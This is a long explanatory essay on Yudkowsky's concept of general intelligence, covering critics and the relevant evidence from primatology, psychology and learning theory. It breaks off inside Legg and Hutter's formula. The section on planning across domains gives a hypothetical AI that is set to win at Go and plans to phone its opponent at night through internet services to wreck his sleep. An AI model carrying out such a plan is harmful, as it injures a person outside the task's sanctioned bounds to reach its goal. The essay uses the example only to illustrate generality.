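# Yudkowsky's Arbital thesis on general intelligence

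## What the page means by general intelligence

General intelligence, as Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term, is the ability to learn a very wide range of subjects without an inborn instinct for each. Humans have far more of it than any other animal, and a chess program has almost none. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea on a reference page titled "General intelligence". He uses it to explain the range of human achievement and to reason about whether an AI that becomes good at one thing will soon be good at others. Critics answer that all intelligence is specialised, that it comes in several kinds, or that humans owe their success mostly to culture.

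Yudkowsky wrote the page for Arbital, a website that Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*, described as a home for crowdsourced explanations, at first of mathematics and eventually of everything. On LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates Arbital's articles to about 2015–2017. The page mentions the superhuman play of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, so it must be later than AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its Arbital identifier, 7vh, suggests late 2016 or early 2017, since identifiers rose with time and 58p was in use by the summer of 2016. Arbital closed in 2017. By February 2025, the LessWrong team had worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. The announcement of the move placed "General intelligence" twelfth on a list of nineteen recommended readings.

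### A phenomenon before a theory

On the LessWrong page, Yudkowsky uses "general intelligence" to mean a central capability that lets humans learn a huge variety of domains for which evolution gave them no instincts. A domain is a field of problems with its own facts and skills, such as Go, carpentry or human psychology. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human who has seen both can picture an enormous dam strengthened on the inside with honeycomb. Although humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only three times as large, Yudkowsky supposes, for the sake of argument, that human brains contain some set of factors that chimpanzee brains lack, and that these add up to this capability. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would also be able to learn a great many domains, including some it "had no inkling of when it was switched on".

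Yudkowsky defines general intelligence without saying how it works. Researchers have proposed explanations, but a definition that relied on one would be "theory-laden". Anyone who rejected the proposed mechanism would then have to deny that general intelligence exists, even though the variety of what humans do outside instinct would still need explaining. Biologists similarly used the word "gene" for decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

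Yudkowsky does make one theoretical commitment by placing the factors in the brain. A critic who credits culture for most of human achievement can accept everything he says about the dam and still dispute that.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, had already rejected the idea of a single master algorithm, which the phrase "central capability" might also suggest. He described intelligence as a system of interdependent subsystems, many of them specialised for internal jobs, as the heart is specialised for supplying oxygen. A body without a heart stops working rather than becoming slightly less capable. He blamed much of AI's early failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would account for the whole mind. On this view, a general ability can consist entirely of specialised parts, so showing that the brain is full of them is not enough to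 show that humans lack general intelligence.

### Weaker than human and still general

Yudkowsky thinks a mind of a different design could have general intelligence without human-level ability. People easily equate the two because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence. Evolution made humans by adding to earlier primates, so people have specialised abilities for walking, running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, on top of whatever general intelligence strictly requires. A mind without those abilities might perform worse than a human and still learn a far wider range of things than a chimpanzee can. It would be a kind of mind nobody has yet observed, rather than something like a disabled human.

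In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky argued that primitive general intelligence would probably appear early in the history of AI. The human line accumulated a great deal of complex machinery that was not general before it stumbled on generality. Human designers can plan ahead and build crude parts that are meant from the start to work together. He therefore thought an AI project would more probably begin with "a complete but imbecilic mind" and improve it. Even this crude version, he added, might need a tremendous amount of machinery.

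For these reasons, Yudkowsky advises against using "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms. Many other authors include human-level performance in their definition of AGI, so two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree over whether it is an AGI. Superhuman performance at a task doesn't require generality either, since AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and has almost none.

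### General without being perfect

General intelligence is not the ability to solve every problem, and humans are better at some problems than others. They learn to walk more easily than they learn abstract calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. They write computer programs using a visual and an auditory cortex that evolved on the savanna, which Yudkowsky gives as one reason they are such bad programmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself algorithms designed for programming and easily write bug-free software. It would then compare to humans somewhat as humans compare to chimpanzees.

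Other problems are too hard for any general mind. A cryptographic hash function turns a string of characters into a code of fixed length. Computing the code is quick, but if the function is secure, nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the string. Yudkowsky's example uses "SHA-4096", an imaginary large relative of the real SHA functions. Someone picks a long random string, computes its hash, and builds a small program that stores the string. When asked which string has that hash, the program answers at once. No other agent that fits inside the physical universe could do the same without inspecting the program's memory or tricking it into revealing the string.

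A trivial program thus beats all of humanity at one question, and no mind is best at everything. Yudkowsky's claim doesn't require such a mind, because it is comparative. Where precision matters, he replaces "general" with "significantly more generally applicable" than chimpanzee intelligence. He considers it a fallacy to conclude from the hash example that human learning is unremarkable. He refers readers who want an absolute standard to the measure of "universal intelligence" proposed by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

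### The g factor and the Fly-Q

Psychologists already had a concept with a similar name. In the early twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he inferred a common factor behind the scores, now called g. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, marks in French and English correlate at 0.67, while French correlates at 0.88 with a central score based on all the tests.

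A simple model produces this pattern. Put all the scores on a common scale, and treat each as a contribution from g plus something peculiar to the subject:

French = *a* · *g* + *u*  
English = *b* · *g* + *v*

Here *u* and *v* are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other. French then correlates with *g* at *a*, English correlates with *g* at *b*, and the two subjects correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. Since *a* and *b* are both below 1, their product is smaller than either. If *a* is 0.88 and the product is 0.67, then *b* is about 0.76, and each subject correlates more strongly with *g* than with the other subject.

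Yudkowsky misreads the figures, however. He takes a correlation of 0.67 to mean that English marks predict 67% of the variation in French marks, and he writes the second correlation as "88%". The share of variance that one score accounts for in another is the square of the correlation, so English marks account for about 45% of the variance in French marks (0.67² ≈ 0.45), and the central score accounts for about 77% (0.88² ≈ 0.77). The error doesn't weaken his argument, because squaring keeps the two figures in the same order and widens the gap between them from 21 to 32 percentage points.

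Yudkowsky brings up g mainly to set it aside. Somebody who wants to build the first heavier-than-air flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, rather than measure a flock of pigeons, extract a central "Fly-Q" that predicts each bird's speed and turning radius, and study that. The comparison works because a statistical factor like g comes from differences between individuals. All healthy pigeons have wings, so wings explain none of the differences among them and would be missing from the Fly-Q, though no pigeon could fly without them.

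The 2002 paper gives the biological argument for this. Complicated adaptations that need many genes are nearly always universal within a species, because otherwise almost nobody would inherit the complete set. Yudkowsky's example was an eye that depends on five genes. If each gene occurred independently in 20% of the population, one individual in 3,125 would have a whole eye. By the same reasoning, nearly all humans should share the essential machinery of human thought, so comparisons among humans will mostly fail to show it. He concluded that AI research should study "the vast store of complexity that separates a human from an amoeba". The later page instead compares humans with chimpanzees, a much narrower gap that excludes vision, movement and everything else the two species share.

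LessWrong's older entry on the term, whose revisions Alignment Forum still shows, distinguishes general intelligence from IQ with a joke: people like to contrast the starving professor whose IQ is 160 with the billionaire chief executive whose IQ is only 120, but very few professors or chief executives are chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky does treat g as minor evidence, since he thinks that if general intelligence did not exist, IQ probably would not either. He makes a similar point about John von Neumann, who was more productive across several disciplines than his academic contemporaries. He gives far more weight to the comparison between species, where the same species that can land probes on Mars can also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

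### Planning across domains

Yudkowsky first defines general intelligence without specifying a mechanism, then gives a description he calls slightly more theoretical. In this description, a general intelligence can learn to model many domains and construct plans that run within and across them. He calls this planning ability cross-domain consequentialism, where "consequentialism" means choosing actions for their expected results, not the ethical doctrine.

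AlphaGo is a consequentialist in this sense, because it picks moves that lead towards a winning position. But it plans only over legal Go moves. It could not have telephoned Lee Sedol in the middle of the night to spoil his sleep before a game, although that too would have made a win more likely. A general AI with the same goal might find the plan by reasoning backwards from the board:

- **Go:** the final position depends on the opponent's moves as well as its own.
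- **Human psychology:** a person chooses those moves, and will choose worse ones when tired.
- **Sleep:** people need it, and interruptions make it less restful.
- **Everyday behaviour:** people wake up to answer a ringing telephone.
- **Telephones:** a call has to reach the right one.
- **Internet services:** some of them connect to telephones, which gives a computer program a way to place the call.

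The plan is possible because a real game of Go, unlike the abstract game in the rulebook, has causes all over the world. They include the computers that AlphaGo runs on, the prize money, the car that took the human player to the match and how long he slept. An agent could intervene in any of these, so an agent that understands more domains has more ways to reach the same goal. But it can use a plan only if it understands every domain the plan depends on. Yudkowsky writes, "If you don't understand humans, understanding phones doesn't help".

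General intelligence in this sense requires more than a large number of skills. The older LessWrong entry on Alignment Forum compares Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated, and calls Kasparov the more intelligent because he would have won in almost any other domain. A machine with a hundred separate skills might do well in that kind of comparison, but if it could not apply what it knew about sleep to a game of Go, it would never think of phoning its opponent to disrupt their sleep.

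### How much a system learns

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their answer under the heading *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* begins with "Yes". They replace the bee and the beaver with a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed.

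The restatement puts more emphasis on degrees of generality. Deep Blue could not even play checkers. A variant of AlphaGo's algorithm broke previous records in chess and also excelled at Atari video games. It could not fetch milk from the shop, but it was more general than Deep Blue. This qualifies the older page, which uses AlphaGo as the standard example of a system that can learn only Go. That remains true of the trained program that beat Lee Sedol, but the learning method behind it could be used for other games, with a new training run for each. Whether an AI counts as general can therefore depend on whether one is judging the trained program or the process that produced it.

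Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging a system's generality more by how much it learns than by how much it knows. They illustrate the difference with two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises a separate list of turns for each place she needs to go, such as the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map until she knows it. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, because Beth has to spend time planning. But Alice would struggle to reach a new place without directions, while Beth could work out the way. Beth can also find a way around rush-hour traffic, and what she has learned would even help her design the streets of another town.

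Someone who watched both women drive to the hardware store every day could not tell which of them had the map. Similarly, an AI could score high on familiar problems with either way of learning, so testers can tell the two apart only by using problems unlike those the AI has already seen.

In the If Anyone Builds It material, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they do not know how to measure generality and that no mature formal theory of it exists. The best they can offer is that one intelligence is more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments. They cannot make this a formal definition because they have no way to quantify environments and challenges. They call their own position unsatisfying and mention Legg and Hutter's formal definition only in a note. The rough version is good enough to rank a human above a fruit fly, or AlphaGo's successors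 above Deep Blue, but not to rank two systems that each learn easily where the other fails.

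## Whether a general ability explains what humans can do

Yudkowsky's main evidence for general intelligence is that humans outdo chimpanzees at so many things at once. His argument has four steps:

1. Humans learn a far wider range of domains than chimpanzees do, including shipbuilding, smithing and special relativity.
2. Evolution did not give humans a separate instinct for each of these domains.
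3. If the domains had no mental work in common, there would be no reason for one species to be better at all of them together.
4. Some set of changes in human ancestors must therefore have improved mental work that the domains share.

Yudkowsky doesn't say how many changes there were. They may include new algorithms, improvements to old ones, bigger brains and other resources, added to the abilities earlier primates already had.

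Yudkowsky imagines an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain, to show how people could overlook the mental work that different skills share. To this Greek, a ship's captain and a smith do quite different jobs, and most knowledge of ships is no help with anvils. Even a trained spearman does not automatically know how to fight with a sword and shield. Someone who has read about the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum might see more in common. Sailing, smithing and both kinds of fighting involve building long actions out of practised shorter ones, which is one hypothesis about what the cortex does, and correcting movements as they happen, which is a hypothesis about the cerebellum. If humans have larger or better versions of both, they will learn all these skills more easily than chimpanzees, even though knowledge of one skill may help little with another. Yudkowsky calls the example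 hugely oversimplified, since learning to build ships also takes deliberate practice and the motivation to keep going.

Humans are the only species with this range of abilities, so nobody can check whether similar changes produced a similar range elsewhere. Two other histories would produce the same result. Human ancestors might have acquired many separate improvements, for language, for tools and for dealing with rivals, which together look like a general advantage. Or they might have become unusually good at learning from one another, and then accumulated knowledge until their descendants could do things that no one would have worked out alone.

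Separate improvements explain old skills better than new ones. People threw stones and outwitted rivals long enough for natural selection to act on both skills, but it did not select for skill at calculus. Someone who prefers this explanation has to add that humans reuse old adaptations for new purposes, as when mathematicians use language. The more widely humans can reuse an adaptation, the closer it comes to what Yudkowsky means by a general ability. The cultural explanation does not have this difficulty with calculus, and psychologists have tested it on apes.

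### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged about two and a half to decide between two hypotheses. The general intelligence hypothesis is that larger brains give humans better memory, faster learning and longer-range planning in general, so children should outperform apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans differ from other apes mainly in skills for learning from and with others. If so, there should be an age, before reading and school have had much effect, when children handle the physical world about as well as apes do but already have far better social skills.

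Each participant completed 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. Ten were about the physical world, and included tracking a reward while cups changed places and working out from a rattle which cup held the food. The other six were social, and included copying a solution, following a person's gaze and recognising what someone was trying and failing to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

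| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported the cultural hypothesis and gave no support to the general one.

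A single task accounts for much of the social gap. The social score averages three scales, and one of them, social learning, consists of three trials in which an experimenter showed how to get a reward. When the food was inside a tube, the children copied the experimenter, while the apes mostly bit, scratched and pummelled the tube, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. Without this scale, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20. That is still a large lead, and the cultural hypothesis predicts that humans will do best at copying.

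The equal scores for causality are less robust because they depend on a single-trial task, using a stick to reach a reward, in which 74% of the chimpanzees and 23% of the children succeeded. On the three tasks that required a judgement before acting, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this and offered a second interpretation, that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including the thoughts behind other people's behaviour. That ability would be broader than the social one they argued for, although they suspect it evolved for understanding people and was only later applied to physical things.

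The children's age also matters. The cultural hypothesis predicts only that physical skills match at some age, and testing children at that age will show a match. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, objected that the study compared toddlers with mainly adult apes, and wanted to see how adult humans would score. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and had spent years handling objects, which may have helped them match the children on the physical tasks. Equal scores when the children are two and a half are therefore weak evidence of what the two species can eventually do.

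Schmitt and colleagues also pointed out that humans tested both groups, so the apes, unlike the children, had to interpret the gestures of another species. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compared such problems with the unequal preparation and unsuitable settings that Stephen Jay Gould criticised in the history of human intelligence testing. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no sign that a human partner made a difference, and that the children were shyer than the apes during testing.

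Later results from monkeys and ravens have raised doubts about the tests themselves. Schmitt and colleagues gave the tests to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, who scored much like the apes. The chimpanzees beat both species on causality, but mostly because no monkey used the stick, and the macaques outscored both kinds of ape on theory of mind. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the tests for eight ravens that the experimenters had raised by hand. The ravens roughly matched the apes on everything except spatial tasks.

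*Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?* (Deaner et al., 2006) pooled earlier experiments on primates and found that great apes did better overall than other groups, with no genus excelling only at particular kinds of test. This is evidence against chimpanzees and macaques being about equally intelligent. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that their social tasks may have been too hard for any nonhuman animal and their physical tasks too easy. If the tests barely distinguish chimpanzees from macaques, then equal physical scores for chimpanzees and children are weak evidence of equal ability.

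Researchers have also disagreed about whether "physical" and "social" are the right categories. *The Structure of Individual Differences* (2010) analyzes how scores varied among the same 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Both species had a statistical factor that reflected spatial ability. The chimpanzees had one other factor, and the children had two, one physical and one social. Pika and colleagues describe a later reanalysis that again produced a spatial factor but did not support the division into physical and social. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026) adds results from 48 apes that took six tasks repeatedly over a year and a half. Their scores on nonsocial tasks correlated with one another, but their scores on each social task did not correlate with those on any other task, social or nonsocial. Like Yudkowsky's Fly-Q, all these factors would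 miss any ability that every healthy child has and every chimpanzee lacks.

Another difficulty is that Herrmann and colleagues measured how well each species did on particular problems, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about the range of things a species can learn. The psychologist David Premack similarly criticised the study in Scientific American, saying that an animal's ability is always narrow and tied to one goal, while humans can apply theirs to many. Two species could score the same on a set of tasks and still differ in how widely they can apply their abilities.

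### Culture and the brains that absorb it

Herrmann and colleagues accept that adult humans have all kinds of abilities that apes lack, but they think children get most of them by using their early social skills to absorb what their group already knows. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* sets out the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's larger historical case for culture. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often could not find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. On the islands of Polynesia and Oceania, larger populations had more sophisticated fishing tools. Henrich believes the human brain tripled in size over two million years because people needed to acquire, store and organise this kind of knowledge. He sees the capacity for culture as a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence.

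One of Yudkowsky's more careless remarks is that human intelligence can work out how to launch interplanetary probes "just by staring at the environment for a while". In fact it took many generations of people who learned from each other. The explorers are a good answer to his remark, because even a capable adult may starve in the Arctic without help from such people.

But the explorers and the people who knew how to live there had the same kind of brain. Comparing them shows what culture adds to a human brain, but not what the brain must be like before culture can add anything. Henrich's account suggests that it must be fairly general, since it has to absorb knowledge about medicinal plants, house building and bone tools. He also gives a reason why a broad ability to learn might have evolved. His main objection is to the idea that individuals invented most of what they know.

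In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue that apes lack the capacity to learn what human culture offers, however much of it they receive. They describe a project in which researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing that began when they were about two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could produce, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he had trouble with longer requests that joined two things, such as a request to give someone both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

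Cantlon and Piantadosi reject "silver bullet" theories, which credit human success to one special adaptation, and theories that credit it to a patchwork of many. A single adaptation for language would not explain tool use, and a theorist who may add an adaptation for every new ability can explain anything. Cantlon and Piantadosi instead propose that humans have a greater general information capacity than other animals. This capacity is the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts.

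They support this with tasks so artificial that no species could have evolved for them. In one, the subject must pick the odd object out of three. Chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508, while children aged three to five needed 203 on average and six-year-olds 96. Baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000 pictures, whereas people can learn more than 2,500 in five hours.

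Cantlon and Piantadosi simulated a learner to explain how a larger capacity could produce new kinds of thought. The learner looks for a rule shorter than the data it has seen. For example, it can replace *abbabbabb* with "repeat *abb* three times" and then continue the pattern. Very short sequences have nothing to compress, because neither AB nor ABA reveals the repetition in ABAB. A learner that could hold fewer than four or five items would therefore find hardly any rules and could only memorise. Many human abilities need about four items at once, including analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar".

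Computer science has an exact result of the same type. If a computer reading an input of length *n* has less than about log(log *n*) of working memory, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which are those a machine with a fixed number of internal states can handle. It cannot check, for example, whether a string of *a*'s is followed by an equally long string of *b*'s, because that requires counting. A modest increase in memory can make a whole class of patterns recognisable.

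This is the most detailed support for Yudkowsky's conclusion, and it offers a simpler mechanism than his open-ended list of changes. It would also fit the results from toddlers and ravens. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that children's reasoning changes greatly at about three, just after the age of the children Herrmann and colleagues tested, and they attribute the success of ravens and their relatives to densely packed neurons. But they concede that information capacity is difficult to measure directly and that researchers still have to test whether it causes the differences. Without an independent measure, saying that humans learn faster because they have more capacity comes close to repeating that they learn faster. The children who learned so quickly had also had years of experience with language, which Cantlon and Piantadosi say increases capacity. Chimpanzees can sometimes keep up with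 people, too. After a year of practice, they remembered the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people did.

### Several intelligences

Other critics deny that humans have one central ability. In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed that people have several independent intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic. As evidence he cited people who excel at or lack just one ability, and brain regions that seem to serve only one.

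Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences requires the intelligences to be independent. *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* recounts that Gardner and a colleague, Walters, worried that a significant correlation between them would invalidate the theory. In *Beyond g*, Visser gave 200 people two tests of each of the eight intelligences, and the scores for most of them correlated. Another analysis, however, found separate linguistic, logical-mathematical and spatial abilities. A defender of Gardner could object that Visser chose the wrong tests, but according to *“Neuromyths” and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, Gardner has admitted that he put little effort into making better ones.

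Neither result would answer Yudkowsky's question about humans and chimpanzees. Even if musical and mathematical ability were unrelated among humans, almost any human could still learn more of both than any chimpanzee, and someone would have to explain why both abilities grew in the same species.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects general intelligence for another reason. In a lecture hosted by the Santa Fe Institute (2025), she argued that there are multiple intelligences with trade-offs between them. Children explore widely, adults use what they know to gather resources, and old people care for others and pass on culture. The three stages need conflicting motives and ways of thinking, so no mind can be at its best in all of them at once.

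These trade-offs are a good reason to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. They are weaker evidence against the claim that humans can learn many domains, because a child explores language, objects and other people. Gopnik divides intelligence by what a mind is trying to do, and each of her three types still covers many subjects.

### Correcting for a bias in advance

Yudkowsky thinks people believe in separate intelligences because they overlook the mental work that different tasks share. They notice the differences between humans, which matter socially, and forget the abilities that all humans have. They can also see how a ship differs from an anvil, but they don't know enough about the brain to see what learning about ships has in common with learning about anvils.

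Yudkowsky argues that learning about the cortex and cerebellum would persuade the Greek that sailing and smithing have more in common than he had thought. People today still cannot build a mind that learns as widely as a human, so, Yudkowsky reasons, some of the mental work that different tasks share must still be unknown. He concludes that if people can predict that further discoveries will move their opinion in the same direction, they should move it now, before the science is complete.

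The rule about predictable changes of mind is sound. Suppose someone is 50% confident that two tasks share most of their mental work, and expects brain research to raise this to 80% with probability 0.7 or lower it to 40% with probability 0.3. Their average later confidence is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, so they should already be 68% confident. But if the research is equally likely to lead to 80% or 20%, the average is 50%, and their current confidence needs no change.

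Yudkowsky needs a reason to expect discoveries of shared mental work to outweigh discoveries of specialisation, because brain research can produce both kinds of discovery. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* matches more than 500 studies of brain function to Gardner's eight intelligences and presents them as support for his theory. Whether or not the match is convincing, a Greek who read that review would conclude that mental abilities were more separate than they looked. Intuition can also overestimate how much a task depends on general intelligence. Yudkowsky himself notes that some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, and AlphaGo proved them wrong.

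Yudkowsky's best argument draws on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If humans learn so many domains through common mental work, and nobody yet knows what most of that work is, then later discoveries should reveal more of it. This is useful to someone who already accepts his explanation of the human advantage, but it gives no independent reason to accept it. A critic who credits separate adaptations could expect later discoveries to reveal more of those instead.

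Yudkowsky adds the usual warning that arguing about why other people believe what they do provides no empirical data about the world. His diagnosis also doesn't fit all the critics. Gardner did concentrate on differences between humans, but Herrmann and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and still concluded that the human advantage was specialised.

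## Whether any intelligence can be called general

Gardner and Gopnik divide human intelligence into several kinds, while other critics say that no intelligence is general, whether human, animal or machine. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued this in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. (An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AIs design ever better AIs.) He wrote that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human's in the problem of being human. He thought the no-free-lunch theorem proved the point in the abstract. Under that theorem, no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems, so he concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.

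The theorem itself is correct. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, describe two versions. In the version that David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees some examples with yes-or-no labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. Across all possible ways of labelling them, every learner gets exactly 50% right on average. In the other version, for every learner there is some task at which it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly.

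Coin flips show why the average is 50%. If all eight possible sequences of three flips count equally, then after two heads only HHH and HHT remain, so the third flip is as likely to be tails as heads. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row, because exactly one sequence continues with heads and one with tails. Past flips therefore give no information about the next one, and even the cleverest predictor does no better than a random guess.

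This result depends on counting all problems equally. If that were the right way to count, nobody could learn anything from experience. An octopus could not learn even the specialised skill of living as an octopus, since tomorrow's sea would be no more likely to resemble today's than to differ from it. Taken literally, Chollet's argument would rule out learning specialised skills as well as general intelligence.

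### Predicting a biased coin

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in December 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule starts from the assumption that every possible bias is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

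Before any flips, the chance of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it is 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about 0.67.

Laplace's rule can't do better than a constant guess of 50–50 on every sequence of coin flips. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a rule that gives more probability to lopsided sequences must give less to balanced ones. But the loss is small compared with the gain. If a coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule gives that sequence a probability about 25 times lower than the constant guess does. If the coin lands heads 730 times, the rule gives the sequence a probability more than 10⁴⁶ times higher.

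Yudkowsky uses the rule as one step in an order that runs from less general predictors to more general ones:

1. A fixed guess of 73% heads is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias, but it never adjusts to any other coin.
2. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on the 73% coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
3. A human can also spot a pattern such as HTTHTTHTT. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads for every flip.
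4. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It would learn any pattern whose program was much shorter than the data, but no physical computer could carry it out.

Yudkowsky calls this order informal, and the placement of humans is its least exact part. Someone guessing a coin's bias by eye might do worse than Laplace's rule, so a human's abilities don't strictly include the rule's. Still, the example shows how one predictor can be more general than another without being the best at everything.

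The order holds only in a world where patterns tend to continue. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that the real world is like this, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. At most about one in 524,000 random strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string, but real datasets compress a great deal. Goldblum and colleagues also turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks could make useful predictions about new examples, although the tables had no spatial structure. A learner built for one domain can therefore work in a very different one, though this experiment doesn't show that it works as well as a learner built for the new domain.

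Yudkowsky responded to the octopus example by arguing that humans solve a much broader problem, which is why humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. The Moon has enough in common with the Earth for people to keep learning from experience there. Chollet also asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that the part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess of 73%, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. The rule would also start at 73%, but its estimate would fall to 13% after 1,000 more flips with only 70 heads. Yudkowsky left open which comparison is right and doubted that it mattered much, since people using their whole intelligence can learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes.

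### Tiny shares and blind spots

There are better arguments for Chollet's conclusion than the no-free-lunch theorem. In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, at which he said humans "suck" because they lack the speed and memory to search through many possible moves.

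Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that humans can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

Humans can learn only a tiny sliver of all possible rules, but the same is true of every physical learner, so this doesn't make humans especially narrow. Imagine a panel of 100 switches and a rule that assigns yes or no to every setting. There are about 10³⁰ settings, and most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which no brain or existing computer could store. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, observed that people would be hopeless at predicting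 a randomly chosen complicated program, and a commenter replied that with limited computing power nothing else could predict it either.

Chess is a better example because machines can play it well. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays much better. The blind spots are also a problem for anyone who judges human generality by listing tasks, because people will think mostly of tasks that humans do, and humans will do well on that list. This bias works in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky describes, in which people overlook the mental work that different tasks share.

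Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun on X that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called the brain an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also accepted that Carlsen plays chess imperfectly, but was more impressed that humans had invented the game with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

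Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, and say that even if brains were, real people would still have limited time and memory. They are right that the idealised comparison settles little. A laptop with unlimited memory could run any program, but one that runs only a chess program is still a narrow system. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is more persuasive, because humans did that with the brains and time they actually had.

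### Universal intelligence

Universal intelligence, unlike general intelligence, has an exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, including humans, animals and machines. They began with the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

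The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of environments whose behaviour a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
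- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of its shortest description on a chosen reference computer.
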